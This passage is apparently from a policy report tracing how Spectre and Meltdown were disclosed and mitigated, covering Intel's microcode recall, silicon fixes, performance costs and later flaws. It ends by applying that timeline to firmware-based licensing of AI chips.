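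Deciding which governments to tell is harder. Governments are customers and regulators, and some might use a flaw to attack others. Manion suggested that companies could choose governments they trusted to keep the flaw secret and use the information only for defence. Microsoft already had a programme that gave qualified governments five days' notice of vulnerability disclosures, but such a short warning would not have been enough in this case because Spectre and Meltdown leaked six days early.

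Senator Maggie Hassan called for ways to require the government's equipment suppliers to notify the Department of Homeland Security promptly. Some companies had already changed their practice. Thune said that when researchers found further variants, several companies told the government about them more than a month before public disclosure.

### Why the secret lasted seven months

Doerr said thousands of people had worked on the repairs and that he was shocked the secret had lasted so long. Manion thought a long embargo was unlikely to hold in a case of this size.

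The small number of chipmakers probably helped keep the secret. Project Zero sent its first report to only three companies, which decided who else could know. Those companies and their partners sold or operated vulnerable machines, so a leak would have hurt all of them. The outside researchers also agreed to wait. Kocher, for example, told the National Academies workshop that he had worked with others to establish and respect the embargo.

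The companies could also change their own products without permission from a regulator or legislature, so they never had to argue for the change in public. A governance feature that needed government approval would lose this advantage.

Project Zero later made complete secrecy harder. Since 29 July 2025, it has published a notice within a week of each report, naming the company, the product and the deadline (Schneier, 2025, *Google Project Zero Changes Its Disclosure Policy*). The notice leaves out technical details. According to The Record, it is meant to give an early signal to those who depend on the affected product. Under this policy, a notice about Intel, AMD and Arm would have appeared by 8 June 2017. Knowing that three processor makers had received reports on the same day would have given other researchers a strong hint about where to look.

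## Releasing, recalling and installing the microcode

After the leak, Intel had to release its microcode while still learning how it behaved on customers' machines. On 4 January 2018, the day after the disclosure, Intel (2018) announced that it had issued updates for most of its processor products introduced in the past five years. It expected to cover more than 90% of these products by the end of the following week. Intel said the updates made computers "immune" to Spectre and Meltdown, but on 22 January it asked everyone to stop installing them.

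### The January recall

Some computers began restarting unexpectedly soon after receiving the new firmware, according to HotHardware's *Intel's Meltdown And Spectre Firmware Fix Is Causing Unexpected System Rebooting*. The Wall Street Journal broke the story, and Intel acknowledged the problem on 11 January. Navin Shenoy, who ran Intel's data-centre business, wrote that "a few customers" with Haswell and Broadwell chips had reported it, and told users to keep installing updates. On the same day, Intel's chief executive, Brian Krzanich (2018), promised in *Security First Pledge* that updates would be available for at least 90% of processors from the past five years by 15 January and for the rest by the end of the month.

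By 17 January, Intel had found the reboot problem on four more processor families, as TechCentral.ie's *Spectre CPU patches can cause unwanted reboots, Intel warns* (2018) reported, so it now affected chips released between 2011 and 2017. Only the newest family, Coffee Lake, seemed to be free of it. Intel could by then trigger the reboots predictably in its own tests. It still recommended that its partners continue releasing the existing microcode at their discretion, according to PC Perspective's *intel responds to reboot issues with meltdown and spectre updates* (2018). It advised data-centre administrators to weigh the reboots against their own security needs.

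Intel reversed this advice on 22 January. In a statement reprinted in full in TechPowerUp's *Intel Announces Root Cause of Meltdown, Spectre Patch Reboot Issue Identified* (2018), it asked computer makers, cloud companies, software vendors and end users to stop deploying the current microcode versions. Intel said it had found the cause of the reboots on Haswell and Broadwell processors and had sent partners an early fix to test. It did not describe the cause.

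Dell, HP and Lenovo planned to return machines that already had the faulty microcode to earlier BIOS versions, according to CRN's *Microsoft Deploys Windows Update To Help Undo Intel's Troubled Spectre Patch*. Ubuntu's change log, which a reader posted under TechPowerUp's report, shows that its developers restored the July 2017 microcode on the day of the recall.

On Saturday 27 January, Microsoft released its own remedy, an update that made Windows stop using the variant 2 mitigation. Microsoft warned in *Update to disable mitigation against Spectre, Variant 2* that the instability could cause data loss or corruption. In Microsoft's tests, the update prevented the reboots even though the faulty microcode was still loaded, so owners did not have to replace the BIOS first. They did have to download the update themselves from Microsoft's catalogue website. Administrators could also switch the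 mitigation on or off with a registry setting.

Intel also had trouble working out which versions were faulty. By 8 February, Intel's *microcode revision guidance* (2018) listed Coffee Lake versions among those to stop using, although the family had seemed safe three weeks earlier. Intel had also told some owners of Skylake personal computers to stop using microcode that worked. Further tests had meanwhile cleared the versions for most of these computers, and Intel then released the same microcode again.

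### Whether Intel should have waited

Kocher told the National Academies workshop that the rush to respond had left limited time for testing the first versions. The dates support him, since customers found the fault within about a week and Intel could reproduce it reliably six days after acknowledging it. Longer trials on a wider range of machines would probably have caught it before release. The leak explains little of this, because computer makers would have had the microcode for only 16 days instead of 10 if the planned date had been kept.

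There was still a case for releasing the microcode, because details of the attacks were already public and it offered protection against variant 2 to people who could not rebuild their own software. The Linux developer David Woodhouse defended Intel's approach as a stopgap in an email of 21 January, also copied under TechPowerUp's report. He called it "a nasty hack" but said that "the world was on fire" and that nobody had needed to turn off the data centres. He considered it tolerable on existing chips only if the next generation could do without it.

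As of 25 January, Microsoft knew of no attacks that had used variant 2 against customers. Some may have gone unnoticed, but the microcode was known to cause reboots and risk data loss. For most owners of personal computers, waiting a few weeks was probably the better choice. A cloud company that runs strangers' programs on shared servers had more reason to act at once, and it had staff who could test an update on a few machines and reverse it. Intel could have released the microcode to such customers first and to everyone else once it had proved stable. Its advice to data centres on 17 January came close to this, but by then computer makers were already sending the same microcode to the public.

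### The corrected versions and the chips Intel dropped

Intel's guidance divided the work on each chip into four stages. "Planning" came before any testing, and "pre-beta" meant early tests at Intel. In "beta", customers tested a signed file under a confidentiality agreement. "Production" meant that Intel had finished its tests and customers could use the file in normal operation. The beta file already had its final signature, so Intel could approve it unchanged if the tests found no fault.

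On 8 February, most Skylake personal computers and many of Intel's low-power Atom chips had production microcode. The microcode for Kaby Lake, most of Coffee Lake and several important server families was in beta. It was still in pre-beta for the main Haswell desktop chips and in planning for many of the oldest chips. Corrected versions for Kaby Lake and Coffee Lake came next, followed by Broadwell and Haswell, according to Vumetric's *Intel Shares Details on New CPUs With Spectre, Meltdown Protections* (2018).

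On 15 March, 43 days after the deadline he had set in January, Krzanich announced that Intel had released microcode for every product launched in the past five years that needed it. Bekker (2018), in *For Meltdown/Spectre, Intel Says Microcode Updates Done, Silicon Fixes Coming*, pointed out that many customers still could not install the microcode because computer makers had to test and approve it for their own systems.

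| Date | Days since Horn's report | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 3 January 2018 | 216 | Disclosure and first public release |
| 11 January | 224 | Intel acknowledges the reboots |
| 22 January | 235 | Intel asks everyone to stop deployment |
| 27 January | 240 | Microsoft releases an update that disables the mitigation |
| 15 March | 287 | Intel completes coverage of the past five years' products |
| 2 April | 305 | Intel finishes the older chips it intends to cover and drops the rest |

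The first microcode release came 216 days after the report, or about seven months. Intel took 287 days, about nine and a half months and a third longer, to provide working microcode for all its products of the past five years. A planner who needs a dependable update should use the longer figure. Both figures are based on when Intel released the files, so neither measures how many computers were protected.

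Intel's updates eventually covered chips going back about nine years. On 2 April, Intel abandoned updates for several chip families, which Help Net Security's *Intel will not provide Spectre/Meltdown microcode updates for some processor families* lists. Intel had produced almost all of them between 2007 and 2011, according to AIwire's *Intel Reverses Course on Patching Older Chips for Spectre/Meltdown* (2018). The exception was SoFIA, a more recent Atom-based line that Intel had cancelled in 2016.

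Intel gave three possible reasons for dropping a chip from its microcode updates. The design might make a variant 2 mitigation impractical, too little commercial system software might support it, or customers might mostly use it in closed systems that were less exposed to attack. Intel did not say which reason applied to which chip.

Intel probably dropped some chips for reasons other than the limits of their circuits. Intel's *microcode revision guidance* (April 2018 edition) lists the dropped Clarksfield laptop chips with the same processor and platform identifiers as the Lynnfield desktop chips, which did receive an update. Some dropped Bloomfield desktop chips likewise share identifiers with the Nehalem server chips, which were also updated. Processors with the same identifiers normally use the same microcode file, so Intel may already have had a fix for the dropped chips and chosen not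 to support it. Anyone planning an emergency change should therefore ask the chipmaker how far back it will support its products, as well as what their circuits allow.

Owners of the dropped chips could still use the software repairs for all three variants, including retpoline for variant 2.

### From Intel to the owner's computer

A finished microcode file usually reached a personal computer as follows:

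1. Intel sent the signed file to the computer maker.
2. The computer maker added it to the BIOS for each affected model and tested the result.
3. The maker decided when to release the new BIOS and how to distribute it. Some makers used Windows Update, while others had their own update systems.
4. The owner installed the new BIOS and restarted the computer. The operating system also needed an update before it could use the new controls.

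The second and third steps could delay a repair after Intel had finished its part. A maker might prioritize newer models or never release an update for an old one. The owner might not know that the BIOS needed updating, because ordinary computer maintenance had rarely included it. Kocher complained that the microcode repairs relied on unrealistic assumptions about the availability of software updates.

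Operating-system patches moved faster because one company could send them to many different computers. By 9 January, Microsoft had released patches for 41 of its 45 supported editions of Windows, according to its *Understanding the performance impact of Spectre and Meltdown mitigations on Windows Systems*. That day it also began sending microcode through Windows Update to its Surface computers, for which it made both the computer and the operating system.

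The slow BIOS route limited the damage from the recall, because the faulty microcode probably had not yet reached many owners. Computer makers were only beginning to release their updates when Intel acknowledged the reboots, according to Tom's Hardware's *Intel's Spectre BIOS Fix Causes Reboots On Broadwell, Haswell Systems*.

The operating system can bypass the computer maker by loading the microcode itself at each start. According to Intel's *The Long Game*, Intel delivered its first microcode of this kind in June 2018, a year after Horn's report. Variant 2 updates could then be distributed through Windows Update and similar services. Linux users already had a similar route, since the Ubuntu package that developers rolled back in January carried Intel microcode, so Intel may have meant the first update it had prepared and tested specifically for loading this way.

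Intel has since used this route whenever possible. For three later flaws, Microsoft offered a package with microcode for dozens of Intel processor families, including the old Nehalem server chips, so owners could receive the update without waiting for a new BIOS.

Loading microcode from the operating system doesn't help an owner whose operating system no longer receives updates, and some changes take effect only if the BIOS loads them. A faulty update can also reach many computers quickly. Redmond Magazine's *Intel Identifies Meltdown-Patch Reboot Problems in Broadwell and Haswell Chips* reported that Microsoft had to suspend its Windows patches for AMD machines in January after some of the machines failed to start. Microsoft resumed the patches after working out the details with AMD. Central distribution let Microsoft pause the patches, but it could not repair a computer that would no longer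 start.

### Cloud fleets and private computers

Large cloud companies could skip most of this chain because they owned the machines and employed the people who updated them. On the day of the disclosure, Ben Treynor Sloss wrote in *What Google Cloud, G Suite and Chrome customers need to know* (2018) that Google had already updated its cloud platform against all the known vulnerabilities. Google had put kernel page-table isolation on every Linux server that ran its products and had also deployed retpoline (Google, 2018). Microsoft said on 9 January that it had updated every server in Azure, its cloud service.

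These are the companies' own accounts, but they are plausible. Both companies had known about the flaws for months and could install repairs before the flaws became public. Google could also rebuild its own software with retpoline, so it depended less on the microcode that Intel later withdrew.

Microsoft's repairs to its Azure cloud servers isolated customers' virtual machines from one another, but a customer who ran untrusted programs inside a virtual machine still had to protect that machine's operating system. Microsoft advised Windows Server administrators to weigh the risk from such programs against the loss of speed before turning on the extra protection, so some servers may have had the update installed but the protection switched off.

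The same division of work is still in use. Google Cloud's *Security bulletins* describes flaws in an Intel technology that protects confidential virtual machines, and says that Google had already installed the firmware upgrades across its servers. Only customers who had received a separate notice needed to act.

Nobody appears to have published a reliable count of how many private computers received the working microcode, or how soon. Intel's 90% and 100% figures are the share of products for which an update was available. Computer makers, Microsoft and the Linux distributors each saw only part of the process, and an installed update might be inactive.

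The nearest substitute is a survey by the Ponemon Institute, which Intel sponsored and cites in *The Long Game*. In 2021, 30% of respondents said their organisations could repair critical or high-priority vulnerabilities within a week, but the average time to apply patches was six weeks. Respondents mainly blamed human error, difficulty taking important systems offline, and security and IT teams that lacked a shared record of their equipment. Adding six weeks to Intel's March date gives about 329 days, or almost eleven months, from the report to installation at an average organisation. This estimate is rough because the survey covered patches in general rather than this microcode, excluded home users, and may not account for the time computer makers needed to release a BIOS update.

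### What the repairs cost in speed

On 4 January, Intel said the slowdown would depend heavily on the type of work and should not be significant for the average user. Five days later, Microsoft reported that the repairs for variants 1 and 3 had little effect on speed, but that the combined software and microcode repair for variant 2 slowed computers down.

The slowdown depended heavily on the computer's age. On Windows 10 machines from 2016 or later, Microsoft measured slowdowns below 10% and thought most users would not notice. Some tests on machines from 2015 or earlier showed larger slowdowns. Microsoft expected most users of older machines running Windows 7 or 8 to notice. Skylake and later chips had more precise instructions for restricting branch predictions, so the fix interfered with less of their other work. The older versions of Windows also entered the kernel more often, partly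 because they drew text there, so the new protections slowed them down more often.

Intel's first server figures, published on 17 January for its newest chips, showed that the loss of performance depended on the type of work. Performance fell by 0% to 2% on general calculation and a test of server-side Java, by 4% on a simulated brokerage database, and by 18% on a storage test that only wrote data and kept the processor fully occupied.

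Google reported that retpoline caused a negligible slowdown. It received no customer complaints about speed while deploying the technique in December, according to eWeek. Complaints are a poor measure of performance, since customers may not notice a small loss or know its cause. Amazon's cloud customers noticed slowdowns as the company restarted servers to install its fixes, according to ITPro Today.

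Google's result also does not apply to systems that relied on Intel's new microcode controls to protect the kernel. Linus Torvalds, who leads Linux development, argued in January that one of these controls, IBRS, was so slow on existing chips that nobody sensible would use it. He preferred retpoline, which already protected the Linux kernel with less slowdown. Torvalds was arguing against a particular set of patches and gave no measurements in that message, but his objection shows that two repairs for the same flaw could slow a system by very different amounts.

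Jonathan Behrens, Adam Belay and Frans Kaashoek made a broader independent comparison in *Performance Evolution of Mitigating Transient Execution Attacks* (2022). They measured how much each repair slowed several generations of processors from more than one manufacturer. Work that made heavy use of the operating system slowed by roughly 30% on older Intel chips, but by only about 3% on recent ones, whose circuits no longer needed the software repairs that caused the largest slowdowns. A test of JavaScript, the language that web pages use, still slowed by about 20%, mostly because of repairs for variant 1 and for a related flaw disclosed later in 2018. Virtual machines and programs that mainly did calculations showed no significant slowdown on any processor.

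The 2022 results include repairs for flaws that researchers found after January 2018, so they overstate the slowdown from the original updates alone. They are more useful for estimating the lasting slowdown, because owners had to keep adding repairs for as long as they used the old chips.

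## Putting the fixes into new silicon

Intel began work on new circuits while programmers were still preparing the software fixes. By early July 2017, the chipmakers had realised how large the problem was. Intel planned throughout to release software first and build protection into later chips, according to Pressman (2018) in *How Intel Is Moving From Software Fixes to Hardware Redesigns*. Ronak Singhal, who oversaw the architecture of Intel's processors, held a conference call every morning with offices in Oregon, California, Texas and Israel, and the time differences allowed work to continue around the clock.

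On 15 March 2018, the same day he declared the microcode for recent products complete, Krzanich announced that Intel had redesigned parts of the processor to protect against variants 2 and 3 (statement reproduced in TechPowerUp, 2018). The changes were to appear first in the Cascade Lake server family and in eighth-generation Core processors due in the second half of the year. The chips Intel launched over the following year only partly matched this plan.

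### The first chips with built-in fixes

The table includes three products that Intel introduced without any silicon fix after Horn's report. Every chip in the table relies on software for variant 1.

| Chip | Launch | Months since June 2017 | Protection against variant 2 | Protection against variant 3 | Core design |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coffee Lake (Intel, desktop) | October 2017 | 4 | Microcode and software | Software | Reused |
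| Whiskey Lake (Intel, laptop) | August 2018 | 14 | Microcode and software | Silicon fix | Reused |
| Amber Lake (Intel, thin laptop) | August 2018 | 14 | Microcode and software | Software | Reused |
| Coffee Lake Refresh (Intel, desktop) | October 2018 | 16 | Microcode and software | Silicon fix | Reused |
| Xeon W-3175X (Intel, workstation) | October 2018 (announced) | 16 | Microcode and software | Software | Reused |
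| Cascade Lake (Intel, server) | April 2019 | 22 | Silicon change and software | Silicon fix | Reused |
| Zen 2 (AMD, desktop) | July 2019 | 25 | Silicon change and software | Never vulnerable | New |
| Ice Lake (Intel, laptop) | August 2019 | 26 | Silicon change and software | Silicon fix | New |

Coffee Lake went on sale four months after Intel learned of the flaws. Intel had probably finished the design and started production before June, so it could have removed the flaws only by delaying the launch. The embargo also kept Intel from warning people who bought the chips that autumn.

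Intel launched Whiskey Lake and Amber Lake together as eighth-generation Core processors, but did not say at the launch that only Whiskey Lake had a silicon fix. Journalists had to ask, and Cutress (2018), in *Spectre and Meltdown in Hardware*, thought Intel had misjudged how much people wanted to know. *Intel's Whiskey Lake Brings In-Silicon Meltdown and Foreshadow Fixes*, from Tom's Hardware, identified Whiskey Lake as the first consumer chip with such a fix.

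In March, Krzanich had promised protection against variants 2 and 3. Whiskey Lake and Coffee Lake Refresh had it only for variant 3, because the circuit change for variant 2 took longer to develop. Cascade Lake had both. Intel had expected to launch it in the last quarter of 2018 but did so on 2 April 2019. Some large customers may have had it much sooner, since Intel often supplied its largest cloud customers before the general launch. Tom's Hardware's *Intel Unveils Cascade Lake, In-Silicon Spectre And Meltdown Mitigations* (August 2018) inferred that Google probably already had the chips, because Google was using a type of memory that Intel's existing server processors did not support.

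A product's name doesn't reliably show whether it has the fix. The ninth-generation desktop chips in the table have the fix, but Intel's *Affected Processors*, a list of flaws and remedies for each chip, includes a ninth-generation Coffee Lake H family that still needs software against variant 3. It also lists a later stepping of Amber Lake that has the fix. Buyers who want repaired chips therefore need to specify the stepping.

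Arm doesn't fit in the table because it licenses core designs to other companies, which later build them into their own chips. Its Cortex-A75 was vulnerable to variant 3, but its next large core, the Cortex-A76, was not. Arm announced the Cortex-A76 at the end of May 2018, and the first phones with it went on sale that autumn. The timing resembles Intel's, but several of Arm's earlier cores were also not vulnerable to variant 3, so the Cortex-A76 may not have needed an emergency redesign to avoid it.

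### What changed in the circuits

Krzanich compared the changes to "protective walls" between applications and between privilege levels. Intel did not explain how they worked, and Tom's Hardware thought Intel had good reason not to, since the details could help attackers.

WikiChip Fuse's *Intel Rolls Out Next-Gen Data Center Portfolio* gives Intel's labels for the two changes in Cascade Lake. For variant 3, Intel listed "hardware hardening for memory faulting". Memory faulting is what happens when a program makes a forbidden read. The simplest repair, which Intel has not confirmed it used, would be to give the instructions after such a read a blank value instead of the secret. In the archive example, the clerk would still open the sealed file early but would find an empty page. Permitted reads would not slow down.

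The operating system must also be able to detect that a repaired chip does not need page-table isolation. Intel added a bit called RDCL_NO to a register that describes the processor. A value of 1 means the chip is not vulnerable to variant 3, so the operating system can leave isolation off and avoid the slowdown. Some chips report this correctly only after a microcode update.

For variant 2, Intel's label was "branch prediction hardening" with operating system support, through a control called Enhanced IBRS. The kernel has to turn on this protection only once, whereas with the original IBRS, some processors required the kernel to renew it at every entry. Judging from how the control behaves, the circuit probably records the privilege level at which it learned each prediction, so that the kernel does not use predictions learned from ordinary programs. Software still has to isolate programs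 that run at the same privilege level from one another.

Although Krzanich described the two protections as a single system of partitions, Intel sold Whiskey Lake with only one of them, so the changes must have been at least partly separate. Intel could therefore release the easier fix without waiting for the harder one.

The new circuits were also meant to recover speed. Cutress reports that Intel expected the software fix for variant 2 to reduce performance by 3% to 10%, depending on the workload, and the hardware fix to reduce it by much less. Intel had not finished testing the silicon when it gave this estimate.

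### Why variant 1 stayed with software

Variants 2 and 3 cross boundaries that the processor can identify. It can check whether a prediction comes from the kernel or an ordinary program (Variant 2) and whether a program has permission to read an address (Variant 3). Variant 1 crosses no such boundary, because the victim's code is allowed to read its own memory. The processor cannot distinguish the safety check that the attacker bypasses from the millions of other branches it predicts.

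Stopping speculation at every branch would slow the processor too much, whether hardware or software does it. *PerSpectron* (2026) describes a hardware proposal called context-sensitive fencing, in which the processor inserts barriers as it runs, either when it detects certain conditions or by tracking data from an untrusted source. This would slow the processor less, but the tracking would require new circuits, a much larger change than withholding a value after a failed check.

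Smith (2018), in *Intel Publishes Spectre & Meltdown Hardware Plans*, did not expect any company to fix variant 1 in hardware that year, because the attack exploits the basic principle of speculative execution. He was too optimistic in believing that it could not reach more privileged software, since Horn had already used variant 1 to read the Linux kernel's memory.

Eight years later, Intel still has no silicon fix for variant 1. As of August 2026, Intel's list gives "software" as the remedy for every processor on it, including the recent Panther Lake laptop chips. A planner should therefore ask whether a chip could detect the behaviour it is supposed to stop, because if it couldn't, waiting for the next chip won't help.

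### How the changes entered designs already under way

A new processor core takes years to design, so fourteen months is fast for a change to the circuit. Intel managed it by changing designs it was already preparing to manufacture.

In *An Interview with Lisa Spelman, VP of Intel's DCG* (Cutress, 2018), Spelman, who ran Intel's server processor business, described how Intel added the fixes to Cascade Lake. Intel started on the circuit changes before the flaws became public. Cascade Lake was by then approaching tape-in, when designers hand over finished work to be prepared for manufacture. Singhal's team delayed the tape-in until the new protections were ready. Spelman called the delay a "couple of weeks hit" and said Intel was making up the time in later stages of development.

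The two weeks were the delay to the product. When Cutress asked whether Intel had designed the fix in that time, Spelman answered that the work "certainly took longer than that". Intel did the engineering in the months before, while the rest of the chip was also unfinished. Krzanich's announcement shows that Intel had a design by mid-March 2018, at most nine and a half months after the report.

Even the two-week figure should be treated with caution. Spelman gave it in August 2018, when Intel still planned to launch Cascade Lake that year. The launch came at least three months late. Intel did not say the security changes caused the delay, and Cascade Lake also had a new memory controller and new instructions for machine learning, either of which could have delayed it.

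The pattern of repaired and unrepaired chips suggests that Intel could include a small fix when it was already making new silicon. To change a circuit, a factory needs new masks, the patterned plates from which it prints a chip. Masks are expensive, and the first chips made with them need months of testing. Intel was already going to pay for this with Whiskey Lake, because it was moving the old Kaby Lake core to an improved manufacturing process. Cascade Lake also moved to an improved process. *Intel's New Core and Xeon W-3175X Processors* (Shilov, 2018) reports that Coffee Lake Refresh was new silicon too.

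Amber Lake and the Xeon W-3175X, by contrast, were existing silicon that Intel had selected and configured for a new market. Amber Lake was the same chip as the earlier Kaby Lake Refresh, sorted to run on less power. Intel launched Amber Lake and the Xeon without fixes, even though it had a fix for variant 3 by then. It probably did so because a fix would have required new masks, an expense these products were designed to avoid. Intel has not confirmed this explanation, but it fits all five Intel products launched in 2018 and early 2019.

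Keeping the old design also saved time outside Intel. Cascade Lake used the same socket and surrounding hardware as the previous server family. Spelman said customers could do much of their testing on the older chips and then move to Cascade Lake quickly. A new core would probably have required more work from computer makers, especially if it also needed a new socket.

Intel delivered the server fix 22 months after Horn's report by revising an existing design. The fix might have taken more than twice as long if Intel had waited for a new server core. In August 2018, Spelman expected Ice Lake server chips in the middle of 2020, three years after the report, but they arrived in April 2021, 46 months after it.

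If Intel had learned of the flaws a year later, all three repaired products would have passed tape-in. It would then have had to order new masks for chips already in production or leave the fix for later products. The lead time for a small circuit change therefore depends partly on luck, and a planner can estimate it only by finding out which designs have not yet reached tape-in.

### How many generations the fixes took

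This timetable spans roughly one to two product generations, if generations are defined by marketing names. In June 2017, Intel was selling seventh-generation Core processors and AMD had just launched the first Ryzen chips. The next table starts from those products.

| Repaired chip | New product generations, by name | New core designs |
|---|---|---|
| Whiskey Lake | 1 (seventh to eighth) | 0 |
| Coffee Lake Refresh | 2 (seventh to ninth) | 0 |
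| Cascade Lake | 1 from the Skylake servers of July 2017; 2 from the servers on sale in June 2017 | 0, counting from the Skylake core already sold in personal computers |
| Zen 2 | 2 (first Ryzen to third) | 1 |
| Ice Lake, laptop | 3 (seventh to tenth) | 1 |

There are two answers for Cascade Lake because Intel launched a server family six weeks after the report. Cutress (2019) noted in *The Intel Second Generation Xeon Scalable* that Cascade Lake has the same core microarchitecture as that family. The AMD row counts Zen 2 as one new core because the chips between the original Zen and Zen 2 used a light revision of the Zen core.

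Counting by generation name is seriously misleading because "one generation" suggests that buyers of the next generation get the fix. Intel's eighth generation included Whiskey Lake, which had the fix, and Coffee Lake and Amber Lake, which did not. A customer who bought an eighth-generation desktop in late 2017 would have received a vulnerable chip, and so would one who bought an Amber Lake laptop ten months later.

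Counting by core design gives a more optimistic result, because Intel's first three repaired products needed no new core. This is a useful precedent for changes as small as the fix for variant 3, but it is weak evidence about a feature that needs a large new block of circuitry.

Chip generations are also a poor unit of time because they vary in length. Intel traditionally renewed its server chips every 12 to 18 months, Cutress told Spelman, but Cascade Lake came 21 months after its predecessor. The next two families, Cooper Lake and Ice Lake, were supposed to follow much sooner and be on sale at the same time. An estimate in months, with the number of new core designs stated separately, avoids these ambiguities.

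### Whether the fixes held

The silicon fix for variant 3 has worked as Intel intended, and Intel still lists the repaired chips as unaffected by the original flaw. The fix also closed some leaks that it was not primarily meant for. One was L1 Terminal Fault, also called Foreshadow, which exposed data in the processor's innermost cache and became public in August 2018. WikiChip Fuse reports that the hardening against forbidden reads had already fixed it.

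Spelman hoped in August 2018 that the new circuits would also protect against other attacks. But in May 2019, *Fallout* (Minkin, Moghimi and colleagues, 2019) described a leak from the store buffer, which holds values that the processor has not yet written to memory. An ordinary program could recover data that the kernel had just written and work out where the kernel was in memory. The attack worked on every generation of Intel processor tested, and Coffee Lake Refresh, which had the silicon fix for Meltdown, was more vulnerable to it than the older chips.

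Fallout was one of a group of related leaks from the processor's internal buffers. According to Intel's table of these leaks, the first repaired steppings of Whiskey Lake, Coffee Lake and Cascade Lake were safe from one of the three main leaks but still exposed to the other two, including the one that Fallout used.

Intel released microcode that makes an old instruction, VERW, also clear the affected buffers when the operating system runs it. Owners of chips with built-in Meltdown protection therefore had to install microcode and operating-system updates, just as owners of older chips did. Intel also corrected the circuits in later steppings of all three product families. In November 2019, however, researchers disclosed another way to reach similar data through an optional feature for grouping memory operations, and some of the corrected steppings needed microcode and software updates against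 that as well.

The protection for variant 2 has a weaker record. *Branch History Injection*, a 2022 study by Enrico Barberis and colleagues, examined how well the hardware mitigations worked. Enhanced IBRS stops a program from supplying the kernel with a false destination, but the processor also uses a history of recent branches to choose between predictions, and a program could still influence that history. An attacker could therefore steer the kernel to one of the kernel's own destinations at the wrong moment.

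Intel had to recommend further software changes. It lists Cooper Lake, a server family with the hardware protection, among the chips that need them, but lists the older Skylake server chips as unaffected by the attack. The Skylake chips were probably unaffected because their operating systems relied on other defences, such as retpoline.

Researchers have continued to find weaknesses. An attack called Inception, published in 2023, affected AMD's newer cores, and AMD repaired Zen 3 and Zen 4 with microcode. A leak called Downfall became public the same year, and Intel supplied microcode for chips including Cooper Lake. In 2024 *InSpectre Gadget*, another study of variant 2, examined what attackers could still do across the boundary between programs and the kernel.

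Two further flaws in Intel's branch prediction became public in May 2025. In the first, the processor can record a new prediction late, after it has already moved to a different privilege level, so the kernel may use a prediction that came from an ordinary program. The second, Indirect Target Selection, allows some jumps to use predictions that the protection should have kept from them. Intel's lists show what this meant for three steppings of the same processor model, which it revised as the fixes became available:

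| Flaw | Stepping A | Stepping C | Stepping D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variant 3 | Software | Silicon fix | Silicon fix |
| Variant 2 | Microcode and software | Microcode and software | Silicon change and software |
| Store-buffer leak used by Fallout, 2019 | Microcode and software | Microcode and software | Not affected |
| Late prediction updates, 2025 | Not affected | Not affected | Microcode |
| Indirect Target Selection, 2025 | Not affected | Not affected | Microcode and software |

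Stepping D has the most protection against the flaws of 2018 and 2019, but it is the only one of the three that needed repairs for both flaws of 2025. This doesn't make the older steppings safer overall, since they need more repairs for the earlier and better-known attacks. The table also doesn't prove that the new protection caused the new flaws, because Whiskey Lake needed microcode for late prediction updates even though its first version had no silicon change for variant 2.

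Intel lists Panther Lake, its newest line of laptop chips, as unaffected by both 2025 flaws, but these chips still need software to complete the protection against variant 2. Researchers outside Intel also continue to work on defences for chips already in use. *Janus* (2026) proposes one for Arm processors that combines a compiler with existing hardware security features. *Enter, Exit, Page Fault, Leak* (2025) tests the boundaries inside processors for leaks, which could reveal some flaws before attackers find them.

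Daniel Moghimi, a Google researcher who helped discover Fallout, explained why such flaws are hard to catch on the blog of SIGARCH, a professional group for computer architects. Engineers do most of their testing before manufacture, on some of the chip's components and without realistic programs. Many buffers passed these tests but later leaked because of how they interacted with microcode and software. Designers had also built many of them before anyone expected to clear them often, so clearing them all whenever the processor switches tasks is very slow.

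Moghimi wrote that Intel had "gotten lucky several times" because microcode could mitigate flaws in its finished chips. He recommended that designers add components they can reconfigure or patch later. A company that replaces a firmware mitigation with a silicon fix should therefore keep a way to update the chip, which it will probably need again. It should also budget for engineers to maintain the new protection for as long as customers use the chips.

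### How long vulnerable chips will remain in production

Chipmakers keep selling old designs after they launch repaired ones. When Intel presented its server sales in August 2018, it was still shipping some Broadwell and even some Haswell processors, a year after Skylake had replaced them.

At a National Academies workshop in October 2018, Kocher estimated that factories might go on making vulnerable designs for up to 30 years, which allows for this kind of overlap. Production could then continue until about 2048, and some of the last chips would remain in use for years after that.

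The estimate is Kocher's judgement, and he gave no production figures to support it. It applies least well to large data centres, because their operators have more reason to move to repaired chips. Spelman expected the security changes to speed up the switch to Cascade Lake. Tom's Hardware was less sure. Customers already had the software repairs, and the repaired chips removed only some of the slowdown, so they had less reason to replace working machines early. Krzanich told Pressman that he expected the effect on sales to be negligible.

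Support for a processor may end well before people stop using the machines that contain it. Intel says its list may leave out processors past the end of their servicing life, and it may not evaluate them for new flaws. Their owners may therefore never find out whether the latest attack works on them. Some customers can pay for longer support, but only for certain chips.

Kocher said it could take 30 years "even if new designs were available today". Intel had started selling Whiskey Lake, which had a hardware fix for variant 3, five weeks before he spoke, but its newest processors still rely on software to protect against variant 1. If a design counts as vulnerable as long as its circuits allow any form of Spectre, the 30 years have not yet started.

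## Scheduling a governance feature that firmware can deliver

Intel's first microcode against Spectre reached the public 216 days after Horn's report, and a dependable version took 287 days. A government that wanted to add a licence or a location check to AI chips already in data centres might hope for a similar schedule. The 2018 schedule depended on six conditions, most of them favourable:

1. The chip already contains a control that new code can use. Engineers found one for each of the three variants, although variant 2 needed microcode to expose it.
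2. Few companies have to act. Only three received the first report, but every computer maker could hold up a finished repair.
3. The vendor wants the change. Intel had to protect its reputation and its sales.
4. The owner wants to install it. The repairs protected the owner's own data, at some cost in speed.
5. The vendor can withdraw a faulty release. Five days after Intel's recall, Microsoft had an update that switched off the faulty mitigation.
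6. A distant party can tell that the update is running. Nobody could do this for most private computers in 2018, but it mattered less because owners were protecting themselves.

AI accelerators in data centres do better than the processors of 2018 on the last condition and worse on the fourth.

### A licence that existing chips could enforce

Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using a Firmware-Based Design*, worked out how a firmware update could stop an AI chip from running without a current licence. The licence is a small file that names one chip, carries a serial number and permits a certain number of clock cycles. A regulator signs the file with a private key, and the firmware contains the matching public key. The chip then follows four steps:

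1. When it starts, or when it has used up its last licence, it looks for another in its memory. It checks the signature and the chip's identity, and it accepts only a serial number higher than any it has used before.
2. If it finds no valid licence, it reports an error and refuses to compute.
3. If it finds one, it permanently records the serial number and adds the permitted cycles to its allowance.
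4. It reduces the allowance as it works. At zero it halts and returns to the first step.

Petrie's example licence permits 10<sup>15</sup> cycles. A chip running at 1.5 to 2 billion cycles per second would use them up in six to eight days.

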